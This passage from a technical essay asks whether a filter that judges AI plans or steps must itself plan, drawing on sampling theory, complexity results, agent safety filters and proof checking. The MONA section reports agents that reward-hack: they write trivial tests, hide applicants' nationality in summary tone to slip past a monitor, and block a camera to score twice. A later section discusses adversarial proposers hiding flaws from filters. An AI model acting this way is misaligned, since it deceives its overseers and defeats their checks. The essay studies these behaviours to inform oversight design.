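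*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in general. As the cut-off rises, the limit on precision depends on how quickly the filter stops accepting good candidates compared with bad ones. A strict enough cut-off gives perfect precision if some good candidates score higher than every bad one, but precision levels off below that if a few bad candidates share the top scores. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as rejection sampling, though it generally needs more draws to reach a given accuracy. Learned reward models can get worse at picking good outputs as n grows.

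Dorner and colleagues also prove that a filter's success rate with few draws does not reveal the limit it approaches with many. Two filters can perform identically up to any chosen number of draws, after which one heads towards 100% success and the other towards zero. This extreme case requires an oddly behaved filter, but even with two well-behaved filters, one can stop improving at that point while the other continues towards 100%. On a school mathematics question, they found that different language-model filters performed alike at first and then diverged. A developer who tests a filter on ten draws therefore learns little about how it will perform on ten thousand.

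A strict filter can also do harm when the proposer gets few attempts. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repairs real software faults, with a language model as the filter. When the agent made one attempt per fault, accepting every attempt fixed 32.5% of the faults. Filtering at a cut-off of 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no other attempt to use instead. The best choice was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

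Another remedy is to check each plan more than once. If two checks each accepted 90% of good plans and 1% of bad ones, and their mistakes were independent, only 1 bad plan in 10,000 would pass both, and the ceiling would rise from 8% to 89%. But real checks tend to make the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging 16 evaluations by a language model instead of using one raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation between evaluations but doesn't correct errors they share.

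Iyengar's results with eight different language-model judges are more discouraging. On 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised these figures to 95.5% and 53.4%, so the extra calls barely helped. When all the problems are pooled, a filter with these acceptance rates reaches 90% precision only if the proposer is already right about 83% of the time. Extra calls did help on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where using nine calls instead of one raised success by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 candidates to choose from. They helped there because fewer of the wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges.

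A system can also use a quick filter and pass doubtful cases to a better, slower one. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) show in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that if the quick filter's scores are accurate probabilities, the best policy is to accept cases above one cut-off, reject those below a lower one, and send the rest to the slower check, such as a human reader.

In the database example, the filter with the 1% false-positive rate would cut 3,000 plans to about 33, of which two or three would be good. An engineer could read all 33, but to reach a final precision of 90%, she would have to be about 100 times as likely to accept a good plan as a bad one, which is demanding but possible. With one good plan in a million, the same filter would send her about 11,000 bad plans for every good one. The filter reduces her work, but the two checks combined must still be 9/p times as likely to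 accept a good plan as a bad one.

### What repeated sampling has achieved

The experiments that made repeated sampling popular mostly used problems with reliable automatic checks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several language models and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a model that fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt fixed 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts.

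The Gemma result is a 300-fold improvement, but it is far below the 86% of problems that 10,000 draws would have solved if p, the success rate per draw, had been 0.02% for every problem. Most of the problems were much harder than that average implies, with p close to zero. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

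Combining different proposers has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that adding Gemma-7B to Llama-3-8B raised coverage on a set of mathematics problems by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Of the 500 software faults in a later version of the benchmark, 26 were not fixed by any of the 175 systems whose results its organisers had published.

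Without a reliable check, most of the gain from extra draws is lost. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B math problems, the share for which it produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.4% with 10,000. The best of their filters, which used majority voting or a reward model, chose a correct answer for 40.5% of problems with 100 draws and only 41.4% with 10,000.

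In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan extended the warning to problems that do have automatic checks. Software tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail, so some wrong programs pass. These false positives cap what resampling can achieve, no matter how many solutions are drawn. Both this paper and the work of Brown and colleagues used models that are now old. Newer models raise p on these benchmarks and so need fewer draws, but false positives still limit resampling in the same way.

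### Where the draws run out

For hard plans, the number of draws needed is a more basic obstacle than the filter's mistakes. Suppose a proposer picks commands at random from a menu of 20, and a migration needs ten of them in one particular order. About one plan in ten trillion is good. At a million plans a second, the proposer would need about a year to have a 95% chance of producing a good one. If the migration needs twenty commands, the proposer would need about ten trillion years, or about ten billion if a thousand different orders work.

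Real systems can make far fewer draws than that. Brown and colleagues mention AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose results kept improving up to a million samples per problem. A million draws supply at most 20 bits of selection. The ten-command plan needs 43 bits and the twenty-command plan needs 86, even though both come from a menu engineers have already narrowed to sensible commands. A proposer that typed random characters would need many more bits.

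A perfect filter paired with such a proposer would reject plan after plan and never receive a good one. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would instead accept a bad plan after about a hundred draws. Developers would also struggle to show that a better filter was good enough. To be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to see it reject about 30,000 random bad plans without a mistake. In general, confirming the rate needed for a 90% ceiling takes about ten times as many plans as finding a good one. Developers could test the filter on plausible bad plans instead, but they would need a source of them, since the weak proposer seldom produces any.

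Developers can avoid this kind of testing when a filter follows exact rules. Williams reported that several proof checkers confirmed Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Such checkers accept essentially no false proofs, and they cannot plan. But no feasible amount of random typing would have produced a valid proof. The system succeeded because the proposer, guided by a mathematician, was extremely capable.

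This weakens the argument that the competence must lie in the filter, at least for filters of whole plans. That argument needs both a weak proposer and a system that reliably acts well, and on hard tasks nobody could sample enough plans to have both. Filtering whole plans from a very weak proposer is therefore not a practical way to build a powerful system. To get a plan for a hard task from such a proposer, a filter would have to act on partial plans, so that the search could keep each good choice instead of starting over.

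## When does judging single steps amount to planning?

If a filter could reject every wrong command as it came up, the random proposer in the ten-command migration would no longer need trillions of attempts. The system would draw until it had the right first command and then start on the second. With 20 commands on the menu, each step would take 20 draws on average, and the whole plan about 200.

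A sufficiently strong action filter would do most of the planning itself. Results from computer science make this claim precise and show which weaker kinds of step filter would not.

### Plans that can still succeed

The clearest definition of an ideal step filter comes from Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They call it a process verifier. Given a partial string s, such as the first few words of an answer or the first few commands of a plan, it returns

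V(s) = 1 if some continuation would make the whole string acceptable, and V(s) = 0 otherwise.

The verdict on a step depends on what could still happen after it. In the migration, deleting the old database gets a 0 while the new copy is incomplete, because no later command can recover the missing data. Once the copy is complete, the same command gets a 1.

Botta and colleagues show the value of such a filter with a simple task. The proposer writes a string of zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin D times, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. Each finished string takes D tosses and is right with probability 1/2ᴰ, so a filter that judges only finished strings needs D × 2ᴰ tosses on average. With the ideal step filter, the system tosses at each position until it gets a zero, which takes two tosses on average, or 2D for the whole string. For D = 40, the two averages are about 4 × 10¹³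 and 80.

The system can also work without the coin, by submitting every possible next symbol to the filter at each position and keeping one that it accepts. The number of checks is at most D times the number of symbols, which is 80 for the string and 200 for the migration. The proposer is then just a short loop that goes through the menu, and the same loop would work for any other task with that menu. So although the same inference failed for the Outcome Pump, the competence here must lie in the filter, apart from whatever skill went into writing the menu.

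An ideal step filter can be far harder to build than a filter of finished plans for the same task. Botta and colleagues prove this with a version of the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose numbers from a list that add up to an exact target. Suppose the list is 20, 12, 7 and 3, and the target is 22. Checking a finished answer, such as 12 + 7 + 3, takes only addition. Judging a first step means working out whether the remaining numbers can complete the sum. Choosing 20 breaks no rule and comes within 2 of the target, but nothing left on the list can supply the 2, so the ideal filter has to reject it. For long lists of large numbers, nobody knows a method that always makes such judgements quickly. With a filter that did, the loop above would solve the whole problem quickly too.

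### Deciding and searching

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has long examined how deciding whether a solution exists differs from finding one. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025) says that search "reduces to decision" if an efficient program could find solutions with the help of an imaginary device that only answers whether a solution exists.

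The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Suppose the device reports that a formula has a solution. The program sets the first variable to true and checks with the device whether the shortened formula still has one. If it does, the program keeps the setting, and if not, it switches the variable to false. It then repeats this for each remaining variable. With n variables, n + 1 questions produce a complete solution, although the device never supplies any part of it. This works because each question concerns a smaller problem of the same kind, a property called self-reducibility. *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (2019) traces it to work by Schnorr and by Meyer and Paterson in the 1970s.

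This method does not work for every problem. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* gives the example of one-way permutations, functions that scramble strings without changing their length, never turn two strings into the same one, and are easy to compute but hard to undo. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography assumes something similar. Every scrambled string has an original, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, but finding it is hard. *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* cites a more general result, proved by Bellare and Goldwasser. Unless two very large classes of problems turn out to be the same, there is a problem whose solutions are easy to check but for which finding a solution does not reduce to deciding whether one exists.

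These exceptions don't show that a step filter can be much less than a planner, because the device in each of them determines only whether the task has any solution at all. A step filter has to determine whether a particular beginning can lead to a solution, and anyone who can get that answer for every beginning can build a solution piece by piece.

Judging whether a partial solution can be completed can even be harder than finding a complete one. *Randomised enumeration of small witnesses using a decision oracle* (2015) considers the task of finding k points in a network that are either all linked to each other or all unlinked. Every large enough network contains such a group, and the usual proof also gives a quick way to find one. But under a standard assumption, no efficient method can tell whether a given set of points extends to a group of size k. This is harder because an ideal filter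 has to judge whatever steps the proposer has taken, while a program that does the task can choose convenient ones.

### From scores to choices

Many real filters return a score instead of a yes or a no, and a score for actions is only one line of code away from a way of acting. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an action-value function q(s, a) estimates the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. DTU Compute's *Lecture 9 handout* (2024), from a university course on the subject, gives the formula that turns one into the other:

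π(s) = the action a with the highest q(s, a)

This "greedy" policy exists for any scoring function, good or bad. If each score is the true long-run value of taking an action and then playing optimally, always choosing the top-scoring action is optimal. The policy never looks ahead, because the scores already account for what happens later.

In text generation, the matching idea is the value of a partial answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) defines this as the average score of the finished answer if the proposer carries on alone from that point. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the value is the proposer's chance of finishing with a correct answer. A system that knows these values can multiply each possible next word's probability by the value of the partial answer that word would create, then draw the next word in proportion to the results.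 It then produces correct answers in exactly the same proportions as filtering finished answers would, without throwing thousands of them away.

The two definitions can give the same step different scores. A clever opening that only an expert could follow up scores 1 under the ideal filter, because a good continuation exists, but its value is close to zero if the proposer is weak. Both scores are hard to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues write that computing the true value is typically intractable, so developers estimate it by having the proposer finish many partial answers and training a model on the results. Some of the foresight in the estimate therefore comes from the proposer's own attempts.

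The size of a step matters too, because the loop over options works only when there are few of them. If the next step of the migration is to write a script that converts the old tables, the options include every possible script, and no filter can go through them all. The system has to sample scripts from the proposer, and how long that takes depends on how often the proposer writes a good one. Making steps smaller reduces the number of options but moves the work from the proposer to the filter. If each step is a single character, there are only about a hundred options, but the filter has to determine whether a half-written first line can still become a working script.

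A filter can also keep success possible without ensuring progress. Botta and colleagues give an example in which a string of fixed length is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. The ideal filter accepts nonzero symbols until the last position, where it requires a zero if none has appeared. The delay does no harm because the length is fixed. But a migration has no natural last command, and listing the same tables again doesn't make it any harder to complete later. An ideal filter could therefore accept that command forever. To ensure that the migration finishes, developers have to limit the number of commands or use a score that falls with every wasted one.

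### Steps that are merely valid

A less demanding kind of filter checks only that each step follows properly from the ones before it. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies such filters for chains of reasoning. Given the problem and the steps so far, the verifier checks whether the latest step is valid, assuming the earlier ones are correct. In algebra, that might mean checking that one line follows from the line above. Proof checkers work the same way.

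Even this local check can greatly improve a weak proposer. Balcan and colleagues call a proposer α-good for a problem if, after any correct partial answer it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α. With α = 0.1 and 20 steps, an unaided proposer might complete a correct answer only once in 10²⁰ attempts. With a perfect verifier, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. If it is allowed up to 100 tries per step, its chance of getting stuck anywhere is about 0.05%. The proposer can also be a team, with one member good at calculus and another at geometry, as long as some member has a reasonable chance at each step.

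The verifier in the paper learns from two kinds of mistake. If it rejects a correct step, the system can usually ask for another, but if it accepts a wrong one, everything afterwards may rest on an error. The finished system therefore outputs "I don't know" when it runs out of tries, and its rate of wrong answers depends on how often the verifier accepts bad steps. Requiring the verifier never to accept a bad step can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes while learning. With 1,024 possible verifiers, a learner that goes by majority vote makes at most 10 mistakes before it settles on the right one, while a learner that must never accept a bad step can make up to 1,023. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to show this, allowing one wrong acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

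None of this seems to require the verifier to look ahead, and Balcan and colleagues say that it does not certify progress. The foresight comes from the assumption that the proposer always has some chance of a correct next step. Such a proposer can never have reached a dead end, so every correct partial answer it produces must extend to a complete one. They note that the assumption suits tasks where "correct" already means helpful as well as valid.

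In one of its examples, a farmer has to take several items across a river in a small boat, and some of the items cannot be left alone together. A solution is a fixed number of legal moves that ends with everything on the far bank. A proposer could keep rowing the same item back and forth. Each of these moves would be legal, but at the last step no legal move could complete the crossing. The theorem gives no guarantee for this proposer, which is not α-good for any α above zero. To solve the puzzle, either the proposer has to avoid dead ends or the filter has to reject the moves that lead into them. In the second case, the filter is the ideal one that Botta and colleagues describe.

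A filter that checks only validity can therefore be much less capable than a planner, provided that something else proposes steps that lead toward the goal. In the database example, the filter could confirm that each command is well formed, stays within its permissions and touches nothing outside the migration, while a language model that knows how migrations go proposes the commands. This stops working if developers try to make the system safer by replacing the language model with a program that picks commands at random from a menu.

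### Small errors over many steps

Real step filters make mistakes, and longer plans give them more chances to make one. Suppose that at each point in the migration only one of the 20 commands is right. The filter accepts the right command 90% of the time and any wrong one 1% of the time, and its mistakes are independent across draws. The first command it accepts at each point is then right 83% of the time. All ten commands in the migration are right only 15% of the time, and all commands in a twenty-command plan are right only 2% of the time.

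That is poor, but a filter of finished plans with the same error rates would do far worse. Only about one in 100 billion of the ten-command plans it accepted would be good. The table shows how low the false-positive rate must be for 90% of the resulting plans to be good, if the filter accepts the right choice 90% of the time.

| Commands needed | Draws with a perfect step filter | False-positive rate allowed for a whole-plan filter | False-positive rate allowed for a step filter |
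|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 4,000 |

Doubling the length of the plan only halves a step filter's allowable error rate. This standard is demanding but reachable, so step filters are a far more plausible way to get good plans from weak proposers.

The calculation assumes that mistakes fall at random, which is optimistic. *Average-Case Complexity* describes a search that narrows in on a solution by repeatedly asking whether there is one at or before a given point in alphabetical order. If the device errs only when that point is close to the solution, it gets very few of the possible questions wrong, but the search recovers only the first few symbols of the solution. A filter that does well on a test of random partial plans could fail in the same way, when the right command and a wrong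 one look most alike. The survey also describes a fix by Ben-David and colleagues, which asks about each symbol of the solution separately. For a solution of m symbols, this method requires the device to fail on less than about 1/m² of the questions.

A small consistent bias also adds up. Rohatgi and colleagues consider strings of the letters a, b and c, where any string without a c is acceptable. An accurate system would use a and b equally often. If the filter overrates every string ending in a by 10%, the system chooses a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters, the difference is too small to notice. Over 10,000 letters, the system produces about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, which is far outside the range an accurate system would plausibly produce. Every string is still acceptable, but the bias has changed which acceptable strings the system tends to produce. In another of their examples, the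 filter's estimates are correct but arrive one step late, so they don't help the system choose the current step, and it behaves as though it had no filter.

A late filter can still reveal that the previous step was a mistake, and a method that backtracks can then undo it. VGB, a method proposed by Rohatgi and colleagues, moves randomly through the tree of possible partial answers. At each point it can either add a step, with a weight equal to the proposer's probability for that step times the filter's estimate of the result, or erase the last step, with a weight equal to the filter's estimate for the current partial answer. If the estimates are exact, the forward weights add up to the backward one, so the method moves in each direction equally often. If the filter rates every available next step below the current partial answer, the forward weights add up to less than the backward one, and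 the method probably retreats.

They prove that this prevents errors from building up if each estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth and the system can score finished answers exactly. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, whereas filtering finished answers can take exponentially long. The method extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 to show that a program that can roughly count a problem's solutions can also sample them with nearly equal probability. Here the filter's estimates replace the counts, since they measure how likely each branch is to lead to a successful answer.

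Botta and colleagues tested a simpler form of backtracking with a very small filter. They trained a small language model to complete strings of matching brackets. The filter was a single layer with 1,024 parameters that predicted from the model's internal state whether the string had already gone wrong. On prompts chosen because the model had failed on them, ordinary sampling completed 33% correctly. Letting the filter erase six symbols up to four times raised this to 92%. The gains were smaller on a realistic task, in which the language model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple function. The share of requested test cases that were both correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%, and larger filters did no better.

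This complicates the idea that a useful step filter must contain a planner. A filter with 1,024 numbers plans very little, but it reads the internal state of a model that has already computed most of what the filter needs. The bracket task is also easy, because whether a string can still be completed depends mainly on which brackets are open and how much room is left. The filter can be small here because the proposer is good, whereas critics worry about the opposite case.

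Backtracking is also limited in practice because it works only while the plan is still text. A system that has already run the command to delete a database cannot undo that step and try another, so a filter of live actions has to judge each one correctly before it runs.

### Always leaving a way out

Engineers who design controllers for cars, aircraft and robots have dealt with irreversible steps for decades. They use a kind of veto filter called a safety filter, which has to look ahead even though it never chooses which actions would be useful. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that this is because an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable.

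A car travelling at 20 metres per second might need 40 metres to stop. If it is 45 metres from a wall, it can hold that speed for another half-second without hitting the wall, but it will then have only 35 metres left. A filter that checked only for collisions during that half-second would allow this, while a safety filter would brake while the car could still stop in time.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this approach to AI agents built on language models. They start with a measure of how far the world is from failure, such as the amount by which a user's bank balance exceeds a month's living costs. The value of a state is then the closest that the system will ever come to failure if it does its best to avoid it:

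V(state) = the maximum, over all policies, of the smallest future distance from failure

A state is safe if this number is at least zero, meaning that some way of acting from that state avoids failure forever. Like the ideal step filter, this definition depends on whether a suitable continuation exists, but here the continuation only has to avoid failure, without having to achieve anything.

The filter's monitor uses these values to judge whether a proposed action is safe. The values also identify the safest action available, so choosing the action with the highest value gives a fallback policy. A complete safety filter has the monitor, the fallback policy and a rule for switching between the fallback and the agent's choices. Pandya and colleagues argue that the fallback matters because refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for example when an AI agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.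 They trained such filters by reinforcement learning and tested them in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. The filters detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained to classify text, without making the agents worse at their tasks, and one filter could protect several language models.

This safety filter is the most literal case of a filter that is also a planner, since its designers trained it to steer the world away from failure. But a selecting filter would need more than the skill of avoiding failure. The safety filter would not block a shopping agent that never buys anything, because the bank balance stays safe.

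*SafeMCP* (2026) presents a guardrail for AI agents that use software tools. When the agent proposes a tool call, the guardrail uses an internal world model to predict the resulting state and blocks the call if it classifies that state as unsafe. It also identifies tools that could cause irreversible harm from that state and removes them from the agent's options for the next step. A filter that removes options can steer an agent as well as stop it, which would be a serious concern if the filter itself were hostile.

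A filter can have foresight without using a large model. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a thin filter that developers compute from the logs of earlier runs, with no training. The filter is meant to keep the probability of an unsafe outcome during a task of limited length below a chosen ceiling, whichever agent it protects. One such filter, computed from the logs of a simple scripted agent, was then tested with three language models. This kind of filter predicts outcomes from what followed similar actions in the past, so it should work best where agents rarely do anything new.

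### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted judge

Some researchers put the foresight in the judge on purpose, as a safety measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method from Google DeepMind whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for everything that follows from an action, so training can discover long strategies that nobody understands, including strategies for fooling the reward. MONA trains the agent to care only about the reward for its current step. To keep it useful, an overseer adds an approval score for how much the step seems likely to help later:

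π(s) = the action a with the highest [immediate reward + overseer's approval]

The approval score plays the same role as the action values in the lecture formula. The agent picks the step with the highest score, and the overseer considers long-term consequences when scoring each step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but failed better tests. With MONA, it had no reason to make its later work easier, and it wrote better programs despite a lower measured reward.

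In the second setting, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly and finances only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA, using the same monitor, did not hide nationality in its summaries.

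The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, while a camera ended the task once it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and scored twice, while the short-sighted agent scored once, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's foresight, the agent had to look further ahead by itself to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, it could look far enough ahead to succeed without looking so far that it cheated.

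MONA depends on the overseer judging a step by predicting its consequences, not by observing them. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval score on the recorded result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job. The cheating came back because the summary's tone influenced the frozen copy too. MONA also does not prevent an agent from gaining approval by making a single step look better than it is.

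Its drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose steps make sense to the overseer. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to relax this limit. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A bolder one estimates how useful the step will be to the agent. The boldest relies on a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, but then has to worry about whether the predictor shares their aims. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention that anything was wrong. The critics' argument about filters applies here, because a judge strong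 enough to approve strategies beyond human foresight raises the same worries as a strong agent.

MONA makes an older proposal concrete enough to test. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested building "approval-directed" agents instead of goal-directed ones. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines an approval-directed agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate most highly after reflection. A goal-directed agent picks the action that leads to the best outcome by some fixed measure, even if no human could see that action's merits.

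Christiano accepted that this would limit the agent, since it takes only steps that look good to both it and the overseer. In chess, it would play moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. His answer was to strengthen the two together, starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and replacing the overseer with a more capable one as the agent improves. This works only if each overseer can recognise a better successor, which means judging a single step with very long-term consequences.

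## Must a filter be as capable as the system it filters?

A filter can be less capable than the system it filters if it can recognise a good action without being able to find one. Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest example.

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. By 2019 mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved it in every dimension. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report for a Chinese technology site, adds that OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version for the proof checker Lean the next day. The key to the proof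 was a new auxiliary differential equation.

Lean is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to the text it receives. It does not plan and could not have come up with that equation, but it can confirm a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 35 years.

It can do this because a formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives this definition, which David Hilbert introduced about a century ago. If the list already contains "n is divisible by 4" and "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even", the next line can be "n is even". A program can check this by comparing the lines. Lean's rules are more elaborate but work on the same principle.

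Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If each line of a 50-line proof could be any of ten legal statements, there would be 10⁵⁰ candidate proofs to search, but checking one of them takes only 50 steps. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the same comparison for reasoning in general. A solver has to find a chain of deductions from the starting point to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test whether each deduction is valid.

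The criterion is also formal. Whether line 40 follows from lines 12 and 31 depends only on those lines, so Lean can check the proof without predicting anything about the world. The result is the same whether an honest mathematician or a hostile AI wrote the proof.

### The competence in the criterion

Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from what was meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless, since no proof of a false statement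 should pass. An error that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse, because a valid proof could pass without showing anything of interest.

In October OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers settles an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

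Reading a formal statement can take a lot of expertise. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena blog's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to the blog, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it.

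So Lean can be simple partly because people use their own competence to write the statement it checks. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. The remedy for that is a more carefully written checker, not a more intelligent one.

The same division of labour is harder to arrange for actions. A developer could write a formal proof that a migration script copies every row of the customer database. The proof would rest on assumptions about the world, such as that the connection stays up and nobody places an order during the copying. Lean would check the reasoning but take the assumptions as given. If the criterion is that no customer loses an order, something else has to judge whether the assumptions are true. Critics of formal methods add that specifying exactly what a program should do is often as much work as writing it.

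### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Many proposals for supervising advanced AI assume that judging work is generally easier than doing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this as a general principle in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. For example, people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a reviewer only has to decide whether it is real, which is much easier.

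Paul Christiano has defended the principle that checking work is easier than doing it by pointing out that people constantly delegate work and then judge the result. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but which anyone can quickly test.

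John Wentworth thinks such examples are a biased sample, because people mostly outsource tasks whose results they can check. Anyone can see that a website loads, but few people can tell whether it leaks passwords. He also thinks people infer too much from P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. It covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it gives no reason to expect that checking is easy elsewhere. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do even though no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

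Problems whose solutions are easy to check may also be easier to solve than theorists had assumed. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and OpenAI's announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving satisfiability problems takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 notes that researchers now have to reconsider how much faster many computations could be, though they still have to find the algorithms.

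Much of the disagreement comes from using "checking" to mean both judging a result alone and judging it with supporting evidence. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, such as 101 × 103 = 10,403. But nobody knows a quick way to decide whether a number with several hundred digits has exactly two prime factors, short of factoring it. If whoever produced the number also supplies the two primes, checking it is easy. A filter may therefore need more skill than the proposer if it sees only the result, and far less if it also receives good evidence.

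Evidence can even settle claims about every possible plan. *Variation in Verification* (2025) mentions dual certificates, which make it quick to check that a solution to certain optimisation problems is the best possible. For example, suppose a migration plan copies 600 gigabytes in six hours. If all the data has to pass through a connection that carries at most 100 gigabytes an hour, no plan can be faster, and showing this doesn't require a search through all of them.

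Christiano responds to the example of programs that stop by arguing that a filter need not decide every case. If it is unclear whether a program stops, the judge can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need precise instruments to judge a borderline pile, because they can ask for a taller one.

This is rejection sampling with a strict filter, so it takes more draws and rejects good plans whose merits are hard to see, such as AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

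Wentworth's deeper objection is that the proposer may be an adversary. It would then look for plans that seem obviously safe but are not, and it could concentrate on hiding one flaw while the filter would have to look everywhere. Christiano replied, much as Leike does, that it is hard to tell whether code has a security hole but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, and that other AI systems can write the reports. He would worry more if someone showed him a flaw that people fail to recognise even after a critic explains it. Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such cases if they existed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. He pointed to juries, which often reach the wrong verdict even after hearing each side explain what is wrong with the other's case, though juries may be unreliable for other reasons.

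Critics are useful, but confirming the flaws they report does not show that no others remain. A critic that shares the proposer's blind spots, or its aims, might not report any of the flaws.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's doubts are mainly about consequences. He has argued that people cannot tell from the output of an AI much more intelligent than they are whether acting on it would turn out well, because the AI will have considered options and effects that they cannot foresee. He also thinks AI methods will extend to anything developers can definitely test, but he doubts that they can definitely test whether a powerful plan is safe.

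Each side is right about the tasks it has in mind. Christiano and Leike's argument requires judging to be easier than finding only for work that people would delegate, with evidence and critics to help, while Wentworth and Yudkowsky's requires judging to be hard only for the properties that determine whether a powerful system is safe. Even a plan that is a thousand times easier to judge than to devise could still be too hard for the filter to judge. Judging never has to be harder than finding, because a filter could ignore the proposal and solve the task itself, but it would then be a planner.

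### Measured gaps

Researchers have measured the gap between what language models can produce and what they can judge, mostly for questions with known answers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes gaps in factual knowledge, computation and aesthetic judgement, which have different causes. A model may recognise a fact that it cannot recall. With a computational problem, it may be able to check an answer that would take too long to find.

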